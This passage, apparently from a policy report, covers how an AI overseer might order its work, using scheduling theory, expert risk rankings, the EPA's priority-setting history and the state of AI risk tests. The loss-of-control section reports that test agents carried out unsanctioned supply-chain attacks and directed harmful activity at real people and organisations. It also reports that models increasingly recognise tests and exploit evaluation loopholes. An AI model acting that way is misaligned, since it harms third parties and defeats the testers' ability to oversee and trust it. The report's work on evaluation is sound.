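At an 80% rate, A takes 16 months if it goes second, and B takes 3.2. Starting with B results in 412 units of total harm, compared with about 470 for starting with A. But the model counts only the number of earlier jobs, so the team is assumed to learn as much from four months of work on B as from twenty months on A. That is an odd assumption for oversight, because it favours doing a few short jobs first, even audits too small for anyone to learn from.

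*Single-machine scheduling with a time-dependent learning effect* (2008) makes the more plausible assumption that learning depends on how much work the earlier jobs normally take. The team would then learn less from B than from A, and after twenty months on frontier models it should be quicker at auditing hiring software. This strengthens the case for starting with A, but only slightly in the example, because B is a small task and there is little time to save on it. Even if the team learned so much from A that B took no time at all, the spillover needed for B to go first would rise only from 5% to 8%.

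Learning also complicates Smith's rule. Mosheiov (2001), in *Scheduling problems with a learning effect*, showed by example that the best order with learning can be very different from the best order without it. According to Lai, Wu and Lee (2009), Mosheiov found that learning makes some problems more complex, including the one Smith solved, minimising the weighted sum of completion times. The 2008 article also found that the classical order is not always the best when there is learning.

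This is manageable for an overseer, who does not have thousands of jobs to schedule. Five risks can be put in only 120 orders, and a spreadsheet can compare them all. The harder problem is that these models treat learning as a gain in general skill, while auditing hiring systems may teach a team little about pathogens. The value of *s* in the formula depends on the pair of tasks, so an overseer would have to estimate it for each pair.

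### Work that takes a long time to build up

In Smith's model, the team works at a fixed speed. In practice, an overseer can often go faster by spending more, up to a point. It could hire ten biosecurity experts in a year at normal salaries, but to hire them all within a month it might have to pay several times as much, and still might not find them.

Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, studied which carbon emissions a government should cut first to stay within a fixed limit on total emissions at the lowest cost over time. In their model, the government cuts emissions by building long-lasting equipment, such as clean power plants or insulated houses, and each unit costs more the faster the government builds, because skilled workers are scarce. For example, retrofitting every building in a country in three months would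 cost far more than doing it over three decades.

Vogt-Schilb and colleagues found that it can be better to spend $25 to avoid a ton of carbon in industry than $15 to avoid a ton in buildings, contrary to the usual advice to start with the cheapest cuts. Installing equipment in industry now avoids emissions and also reduces how much the government will have to install in a hurry later. This second benefit is larger in sectors that have more left to do or need more expensive equipment. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues say both are true of industry, but their table shows a larger potential for cuts in buildings (about 6 billion tons a year, against 4 in industry), so the result in this example seems to depend on industry's higher costs.

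In a conventional model, where a government can choose any level of cuts each year, the best plan is to spend $100 billion in the first year and cut emissions by 12 billion tons. In the model with scarce workers, it is to spend $300 billion in the first year and cut less than 1 billion tons. Most of that early spending leads to cuts only in later years, so an overseer of AI that followed a similar plan would have few results in its first year.

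This argument is separate from spillover, because starting early is worthwhile even though nobody in the model learns anything. It depends on equipment costing more the faster it is built. Otherwise, the government could wait until a certain date and then clean up a whole sector at once. Similarly, if money can't quickly buy competent testers of dangerous AI capabilities, that favours starting to build the team now, even if audits of hiring systems would prevent more harm per dollar this year.

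The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, though. In a summary for the policy site VoxEU, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues recommend starting with the most difficult sectors and "leaving the easier things for later". But in the model, the government invests in every sector from the beginning and is willing to pay more per ton in the difficult ones. Each sector has its own workers, so faster work on factories does not slow down work on houses. If an overseer draws its auditors of hiring systems and its model testers from the same twenty people, more work on one task leaves less time for the other. The model also requires every sector to reach zero emissions eventually. In Driesen's terms, it is about ordering and allocation, and it is no help to an overseer that will have to leave some risks alone for good.

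Some jobs take a long time partly because they involve waiting. Suppose the team spends the first 6 of A's 20 months waiting for security clearances or a new legal power, and can do no other work on A until they arrive. It can apply on the first day, do B in the first 4 months, and still finish A in month 20. Total harm is 412 units, compared with 472 for doing A and then B. In this case the team starts the hard task first and finishes the easy one first, so it mostly doesn't have to choose between the two orders.

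### What the models leave out

An overseer does not know the numbers that go into Smith's rule, and so may put two tasks in the wrong order. This makes little difference when their ratios are similar. If A turned out to take 30 months instead of 20, the team should have started with B, but starting with A would have raised the total by only 10 units, out of about 700.

Ayalon and Cohen (2026) show in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that if jobs can take up to α times as long as estimated, a team that follows Smith's rule using the estimates will do at most √α times as badly as a team that knew the true times. For example, if some jobs take four times as long as expected and the rest take as long as expected, the team does at most twice as badly. No other fixed method of ordering jobs from the same estimates can guarantee a better result unless it interrupts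 jobs partway through.

The paper is about unknown durations, while an AI overseer is probably more uncertain about harm. The same limit applies to harm when there is one team, because, as an exercise in Lenstra and Shmoys's book shows, swapping every job's cost rate with its duration and reversing the order leaves the total cost unchanged. If an overseer's estimates of harm could be ten times too high or ten times too low, α is 100, and the guarantee is only that the chosen order will lead to at most ten times as much harm as the best one, which is close to no guarantee. The next step has to be improving the estimates, because a more elaborate scheduling rule would not replace them.

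Smith's rule also assumes that the whole team works on one task at a time. Splitting the team does not help by itself. If half the team works on each task until B is done, and then everyone works on A, B finishes in month 8 and A in month 24. Total harm is then 504 units, more than if the team did the tasks one at a time in either order. But splitting helps when a task cannot use everyone. If fifteen people could finish A as fast as twenty, the other five could complete B in 16 months without delaying A, and total harm would fall to 448 units. Testing for dangerous capabilities may well be such a task, since employment lawyers and statisticians can do only some of the work.

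If an overseer has several teams, each team can take the next task on the list when it becomes free. Ayalon and Cohen cite a classical result that this is at most about 21% worse than the best plan when the durations are known. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a report on a Georgia Tech project from the late 1980s, found that the rule is also nearly optimal on average when durations are random. For a large overseer, the loss from following a simple list is probably small compared with the errors in its estimates of harm.

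Weick expected small wins to attract allies and money, which could enlarge the team. If finishing B persuaded the legislature to expand the team from twenty people to twenty-five, A would take 16 months instead of 20, the same as with a spillover of 20%, even if the team had learned nothing from B. But the calculation assumes that the team starts A the day it finishes B. At a spillover of 25%, with constant harm, doing B first saves 80 units. If the auditors then spend four extra months on hiring software because they have clients and a budget for it, the delay cancels that saving. An overseer should count some lock-in of this kind against starting with B.

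The most serious omission is harm after which no later task matters. Smith's rule adds up harm month by month, as if the overseer could always carry on with the rest of the list. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each month until the team finishes A. With a spillover of 10%, doing B first delays A by two months, which raises the chance of the catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. Since finishing B early saves 60 units, doing B first is the worse choice if the catastrophe would cause more than about 30,000 units of harm, or more than eight centuries of B's harm. Many people would say that an engineered pandemic that killed billions is worse than eight centuries of biased hiring. But the conclusion depends on the monthly chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows, and a spillover of 20% would still remove the extra exposure.

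Setting priorities is harder still when a society faces several catastrophes at once. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that the society cannot decide which ones to avert by judging each separately. Even if the benefit of averting each catastrophe exceeds the cost, it does not follow that the society should avert them all. An overseer would make this mistake if it calculated separate ratios of benefit to cost for pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, then worked down the list.

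Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, people trying to prevent catastrophes should work earlier and prioritize risks that might come early. This is because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work on the same risk has diminishing returns, and more people will probably be working on the later risks by the time they are close. By this reasoning, an overseer should give extra weight to a danger that might arrive next year, even if it is more likely to arrive in ten years.

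Ord (2014), in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, argues that some work is worth more when done early, such as improving one's own abilities and attracting more people, while other work is worth more later, when it is easier to see what the problem requires. This supports building competence before attempting the hardest tests, though a team could build that competence by testing either frontier models or hiring software.

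## Expert rankings of AI risks

Smith's rule requires an estimate of how much harm each risk does. The gravest AI risks have no past disasters to count, so the usual substitute is to ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

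The experts estimated the harm that 24 risks could cause over the next five years. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

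On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. For the last column, the experts assumed that governments and organizations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
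|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Competitive dynamics means a race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems, and power centralization means that AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands. An overseer could not simply work down this list, because some of the categories overlap. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A team of testers could also do little about a race between countries, which is mainly a problem for diplomats, or about concentrated wealth, which is mainly one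 for legislators and competition authorities.

### How firm the ranking is

The intervals for the top four risks overlap so much that another group of experts could easily rank them differently. The intervals also don't measure the experts' accuracy. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths.

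Average severity is a poor guide to expected harm. Financial losses count as substantial from $1 million, severe from $100 million and catastrophic from $100 billion, so each step up the scale multiplies the harm at least a hundredfold but adds only one point to the score being averaged. This is why false information nearly ties with dangerous capabilities, although its chance of catastrophe is almost nine percentage points lower. An overseer that cares about expected harm should use the chance of catastrophe instead, since catastrophes account for most of that harm.

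Even that column mixes very different events. American agencies commonly value a prevented death at around $10 million, which makes a million deaths about a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also has no level above catastrophic, so an engineered epidemic that killed billions would score the same as a very expensive cyberattack, even though the case for starting with the highest-risk uses depends heavily on the difference between the two.

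All 272 experts could also choose up to three of the 24 risks as their top personal concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity.

One likely reason for the difference is that only specialists rated each risk's severity, whereas everyone could name any risk as a concern, including vivid ones outside their field. The experts may also care about harms that the severity scale barely covers. It has columns for things such as deaths, money, privacy and democracy, but none for a lonely person's dependence on a chatbot.

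### What the mitigation scenario shows

With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. These were among the largest falls, which might suggest that the gravest risks are also the most tractable. If so, oversight would begin in the same place whether it put the highest-risk uses or the most tractable ones first.

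Saeri and colleagues explain why their data cannot establish this. The experts may think that mitigations work better on these risks, or that people are already putting them in place. But a higher estimate can also fall further, which they call "mathematical headroom". If mitigations halved every risk, a 20% risk would drop by 10 percentage points and a 10% risk by only 5, even though the mitigations worked equally well on both.

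How much room each risk had to fall may not fully explain how much it fell. Power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by only 7 points. This evidence is weak, because partly different people rated the two risks and the intervals are wide.

The missing information about cost matters more to an overseer than headroom does. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points is worthwhile whether or not a smaller risk could have fallen as far. But the survey did not say what the mitigations were or how much they would cost, so one expert may have imagined a few more testers and another an international treaty. An overseer therefore cannot work out tractability from the fall in risk alone, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they left tractability "untouched".

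The mitigations also changed which risks stood out. Environmental harm caught up with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12%, and inequality and unemployment caught up with power centralization at 11%. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, fewer than rated any other risk. Still, the result suggests that today's largest risks may not be the largest once governments have taken the cheaper precautions.

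### Ranking by urgency

To set priorities, the World Internet Conference report whose survey of 24 countries was mentioned earlier instead sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long there is to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could undo it. Each combination of urgency and consequences calls for a different kind of work.

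| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly, warn people and stop the harm spreading | Test before release and keep the means to intervene |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

The World Internet Conference considers crime and other misuse, unreliable information, and failures in critical systems the most pressing risks today, largely because they already do considerable harm. It treats catastrophic risks as potentially severe but uncertain in their causes and likelihood.

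Part of its evidence is a database of media reports of AI incidents and hazards, which grew from about 2,700 records in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference warns that this increase does not measure growth in actual incidents. Media counts also cover some harms better than others. Journalists quickly learn of a deepfake of a politician, but a rejected applicant may never find out that biased software was responsible. An engineered epidemic would appear in the counts only when it was too late to prevent.

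Ranking by harm that has already occurred therefore tends to place unprecedented dangers too low. The grid partly corrects for this by calling for testing before release when a danger is urgent and hard to reverse. Like the Delphi study, it also places cyberattacks near the top. In Driesen's terms, though, the grid helps more with allocation than with ordering, because it sets no numerical thresholds and an overseer with one team would still have to decide whether to respond to current frauds or test a model due out next month.

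### The EPA's attempt to rank its problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar choice in the 1980s. Congress was about to expand the agency's hazardous waste program, and Al Alm, then deputy administrator, had to choose among programs to find the money. Alm recalls in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) that the agency had no process for making that choice. A first staff study alarmed managers who had taken no part in it, so the agency brought its senior people into a larger study, *Unfinished Business* (1987).

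*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes how about 75 managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 problems. They ranked each problem separately for cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare", such as poor visibility and corroded buildings. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. Indoor radon ranked high for health but low for ecosystems, while global warming did the reverse. The experts did not try to combine the lists, so anyone who wanted a single ranking had to decide how to weigh damage to ecosystems against cases of cancer.

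Much of the ranking was guesswork. The agency had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might have qualified. The experts had to judge whether those 30 were the most dangerous or only a small part of a much larger problem.

The experts' rankings differed sharply from the agency's priorities. The agency put great effort into hazardous waste sites, which ranked medium or low, and little into radon, ozone depletion and global warming. Its priorities were closer to the public's views, which ranked chemical waste near the top and global warming near the bottom. In hindsight, the experts' attention to global warming is a reason to consult them.

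Morgenstern noted that the experts had ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already working hard on it, as with industrial water pollution. The ranking might show where to add effort, but not where cutting effort would be safe. The project had also deliberately ignored how controllable each risk was, partly to make it less threatening to participants. Without that information, Morgenstern wrote, nobody could be certain that shifting effort to the higher risks would be an improvement.

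The sequel, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), came from a committee of 39 outside scientists, engineers and managers. Its first recommendation was to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which is closer to a tractability-first order than the report's reputation suggests. Alm explained in EPA Journal that an agency might be able to greatly reduce a moderately high risk at low cost, while a higher risk might be less feasible and much more expensive to address.

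Even this committee found it hard to separate the size of a risk from the quality of the data. It named four high risks to human health, including indoor air pollution and contaminated drinking water. It left out pesticide residues on food because the supporting data were weaker, although large populations might be exposed to them too. A ranking meant to order risks by severity can therefore favour those with better data.

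New data could also change an estimate. In April 1991, a NASA study found that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned nearly twice as much as scientists had thought a few months earlier. The EPA's forecast of additional skin cancer deaths rose 21-fold, to 200,000 over fifty years.

### The case against "worst things first"

William Reilly, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1989, campaigned for priorities based on risk but met resistance. *Worst Things First?* (1994), edited by Finkel and Golding, collects papers from a conference on the subject in Annapolis in November 1992. The book compares the agency's approach with three alternatives, based on preventing pollution, environmental justice and technological innovation.

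Some critics described in *Worst Things First?* objected that collecting the data for a ranking would delay action on obvious and urgent problems. An AI overseer could cause the same kind of delay if it spent a year comparing 24 risks while employers kept using a program that everyone knew was biased. But a rough ranking need not take that long, and the EPA came to neglect radon by acting on whatever seemed obvious.

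Another objection was that a risk's total harm doesn't show who is hurt. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who supported ranking, noted in EPA Journal that coal miners in Appalachia would pay far more than the average citizen for reductions in acid rain, and that poor people were said to suffer more from pollution. Biased hiring raises the same problem because the groups it harms are often already worse off. If fairness matters in its own right, an overseer might reasonably audit hiring software sooner than its total harm alone would justify.

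Many environmentalists also resented leaving such decisions to technical experts. Jonathan Lash, a co-chair of the 1990 committee, wrote that risk assessors answer "the narrowest of questions", such as the risk of cancer in a hypothetical population with an assumed exposure. The committee itself thought that values should influence any ranking, since science cannot determine whether a risk to infants is worse than one to old people. This is a good argument for publishing the value judgments and letting elected officials change them, but a weaker one against estimating risks at all, because officials who refuse to compare risks still favour some over others.

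The most practical objection was to ranking problems instead of solutions. Some critics wanted agencies to compare the alternatives to a hazardous activity, including not doing it, rather than argue at length over exactly how hazardous it was. For example, an employer may be able to replace a biased hiring program with structured interviews whether discrimination ranks third or twentieth.

Alm wrote that the 1987 report had limited impact on the EPA's priorities. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that a dozen or so separate environmental laws gave the agency little room to set priorities by risk. CAISI's seventeen assignments could similarly limit the effect of an AI risk ranking.

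The idea was more influential in Congress, which by 1994 was considering proposals to make the EPA analyse the risks, costs and benefits of its regulations (Schierow, 1994, *Risk Analysis and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Environmental Regulations*). People who wanted cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections also came to use *Unfinished Business* against their opponents.

### From a ranking to an order

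Rankings are most useful for finding neglected risks. Morgenstern suspected that the first dollars spent on a problem usually do the most good, so a serious risk that has had little attention probably deserves some research and public education even before anyone knows how to regulate it. This is a sensible default for AI too. It favours giving every grave risk at least a few staff, but it doesn't show which risk should get a team of twenty.

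The Delphi figures show how far a ranking falls short of that. Suppose biased hiring falls under the risk least likely to become catastrophic. The experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance, so dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, are at most about four times as likely as that risk to cause a catastrophe. If all catastrophes were equally bad and each job would remove its whole risk, Smith's rule would put the hiring audits first whenever they took less than about a quarter as long as the other job. The audits in the earlier example took a fifth as long, so they would go first.

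But if a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities were on average ten times as bad, the audits would come first only if they took less than a fortieth as long as frontier testing, so frontier testing would easily come first. The survey can't be used to tell which case is right, because its top severity level has no upper limit. Saeri and colleagues suggest one study to agree on a better severity scale and another to rate how effective and tractable particular mitigations are. An overseer would need both to turn their ranking into a schedule.

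## Which AI risks can be measured today

An overseer has to know whether anyone can measure a risk before it can estimate how tractable that risk is. Many AI tests are good enough for research but not reliable enough for an overseer to defend a failing result if the company disputed it.

A breathalyser is a useful standard for judging tests of AI risk. It is valid because it gives a fair estimate of a driver's blood alcohol, and repeatable because two officers with two machines get nearly the same reading. The law sets the limit before any driver is tested, and researchers have linked drivers' alcohol levels to crashes. A test missing one or more of these four properties can still inform an overseer, but it is a weak basis for a ban or a fine.

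Few AI tests have all four. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes three places where tests of AI agents go wrong: the tasks, the simulated users or surroundings, and the scoring. As a heuristic, Caban multiplies the shares of useful information left after each loss, so a test that loses 30% through its tasks, 20% through its simulation and 25% through its scoring would keep 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban could not estimate the loss from scoring for any of the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in the paper. But some individual faults are obvious. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

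Caban also surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 did not report how much their scorers agreed beyond chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for tests that decide whether a company may release a system, and 0.67 for exploratory research. A regulator does not have to adopt one engineer's cut-offs, but it would need a rule of this kind before going to court.

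### Cyberattacks

Among the gravest risks, cyberattack skills have the best tests. UK AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and gives an AI agent a goal to achieve there without help, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agent either gets the data or doesn't, so there is little room for disagreement about the score.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports, and also beat a simulated industrial control system where every earlier model had failed. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement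 from three to six may be partly luck.

UK AISI then built harder ranges. On December 1, it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions.

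*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. They had to recover a scrambled version of the main administrator's password for the research section. UK AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to form hypotheses about the defences, test them, and build or repair their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

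Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. The computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system was watching for intruders. UK AISI also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, giving them a better start than UK AISI intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

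The lack of defenders probably matters most, because an intrusion that takes 15 hours gives a security team time to notice it. But the models might have done better with a bigger budget or a person steering them, and UK AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The test is therefore strong evidence that a model can get through a hardened network on its own. It is weak evidence about how many real companies a model could break into, and the link between scores and harm is the least developed part of even the best tests.

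*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports a similar jump on different tests, which include attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. The two evaluators' agreement on the direction is reassuring. But both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI, and a regulator could not safely write them into a rule.

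The most relevant threshold comes from OpenAI, which rates a model's cyber skills as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits this description quite well, and OpenAI had already said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. But OpenAI can change this threshold, so an overseer would have to adopt its own.

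Even with these gaps, cyberattack is the clearest case in which a grave danger is also one that an overseer can measure.

### How long a test lasts

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Instead, a model completed it less than eight months after the first success on The Last Ones, a much easier range. Progress had already been faster than UK AISI expected once before. UK AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, and tracks the longest tasks that models can do with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that UK AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this task length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

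Researchers call a test saturated once every new model passes it. They can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous or how fast the danger is growing. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a fixed threshold, so saturation is a smaller problem for a regulator who relies on a threshold than for a researcher who tracks trends.

IFP expects a finished set of tests to last for years, which looks too optimistic for cyberattacks. This is a serious problem for the budget, because an overseer that plans to build its frontier tests and then move the engineers to testing hiring software may need them back within the year.

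### Biological weapons

Testers usually ask a model questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of specialists. In a more expensive design, novices attempt a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one. Researchers then compare the results of novices who had the model's help with those of novices who didn't.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company can fail to rule out a danger either because its model is dangerous or because its test is imprecise. The right precautions may be the same in both cases, but a regulator that wanted to ban one model and allow another would need to know whether the model or the test was the reason.

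The steps that follow an AI system's advice are the hardest to measure. Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon also has to obtain materials, develop practical skills, and produce and release the agent. Nobody can ethically test the whole sequence, so estimating harm from a system's test score will always depend on expert judgement. This is true even for the AI Security Institute, which has studied more than 30 frontier systems in work that covers biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

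Measuring whether a model's safeguards work is much easier than measuring how dangerous the model is. For example, testers can record how long they need to extract forbidden advice from it. An overseer could therefore require and test strong safeguards on any model that might be dangerous, without first determining the level of danger.

### Loss of control

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as a failure in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour.

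*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU code names. Of these, 56,249 dealt with discriminatory bias, 31 with cyberattacks, and 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, a widely repeated finding that suggests nobody tests for them.

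Caban overstates the finding by describing it as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". The original study, by Prandi and colleagues, covers six benchmarks, most of them general exams that developers often quote. It leaves out coding benchmarks, which have some bearing on automated AI research, and a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to the study's own table. Its total question count also appears to include about 100,000 practice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam whose actual test has about 14,000.

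None of this changes the zero counts. A language model sorted the questions, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597. The study is good evidence that an overseer would learn almost nothing about loss of control from the tests that developers commonly reported in 2025. But it does not cover cyber ranges or the private tests that UK AISI and METR run, so it is no evidence that specialised tests do not exist.

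Evaluations of loss-of-control risk do exist, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* argues that many report scores without linking them to the risk. In September 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The difference is worrying, but nobody knows how to convert it into a probability that a company will lose control of a model.

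Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This weakens tests of tendencies more than tests of skills. A model that breaks into a hardened network has the skill to do so, whether or not it has recognised the test. But a model that behaves well in a simulation may do so only because it has recognised the simulation, and one that behaves badly may be treating the scenario as a game. Loss of control is therefore harder to measure, because it depends heavily on tendencies.

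Some of the most direct evidence came from an accident during a cyber test at the UK's AI Security Institute. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Agents in the test had directed "sustained, potentially harmful activity" at real people and organisations, Mobile Europe reports. The institute had been testing seven models over 122 runs. In 10 runs (8%), agents went beyond what the testers had intended, and 17 of the 19 recorded cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. These agents had orders to hack something, so the 8% rate does not apply to ordinary use. The incident does show that an overseer needs secure facilities before it tests the most capable models, which adds to what a new institution must get right.

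### Automated AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, every other danger may arrive sooner, so the speed-up is worth measuring even though it harms nobody directly.

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives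 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The evidence of an acceleration seems fairly secure, but the estimate of its size does not. That estimate also depends on access to models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the data included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. An overseer that can test only public models will tend to notice an acceleration late.

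Much of the evidence on AI's ability to do AI research comes from tasks with clear answers, but a good deal of research is not like that (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities, in its full title, as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, newer models were close to METR's bar on this kind of work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. One METR researcher expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

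Staff surveys are a poor way to measure AI risk. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of how its employees used its models gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

There is no agreed threshold either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. A court would struggle to decide when a model has crossed a threshold if the company and an evaluator with unusual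 access can differ over it. Other researchers cannot check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Manipulation

Researchers typically measure persuasion by showing some people messages written by a model and others messages written by a person, then comparing how much each group's views change. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in such experiments.

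Researchers can repeat an experiment of this kind, but they can learn little from it about an election in which people hear from many sources over several months. It is also hard to say how much persuasion is too much. Advertisers and politicians persuade people legally, so a threshold would have to separate manipulation from ordinary argument, which is a political and ethical question as much as a technical one.

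Counting test questions is most misleading for harmful manipulation. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88.2% of their questions bear on this risk, but that figure includes questions about false statements and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

### Biased hiring and errors in face recognition

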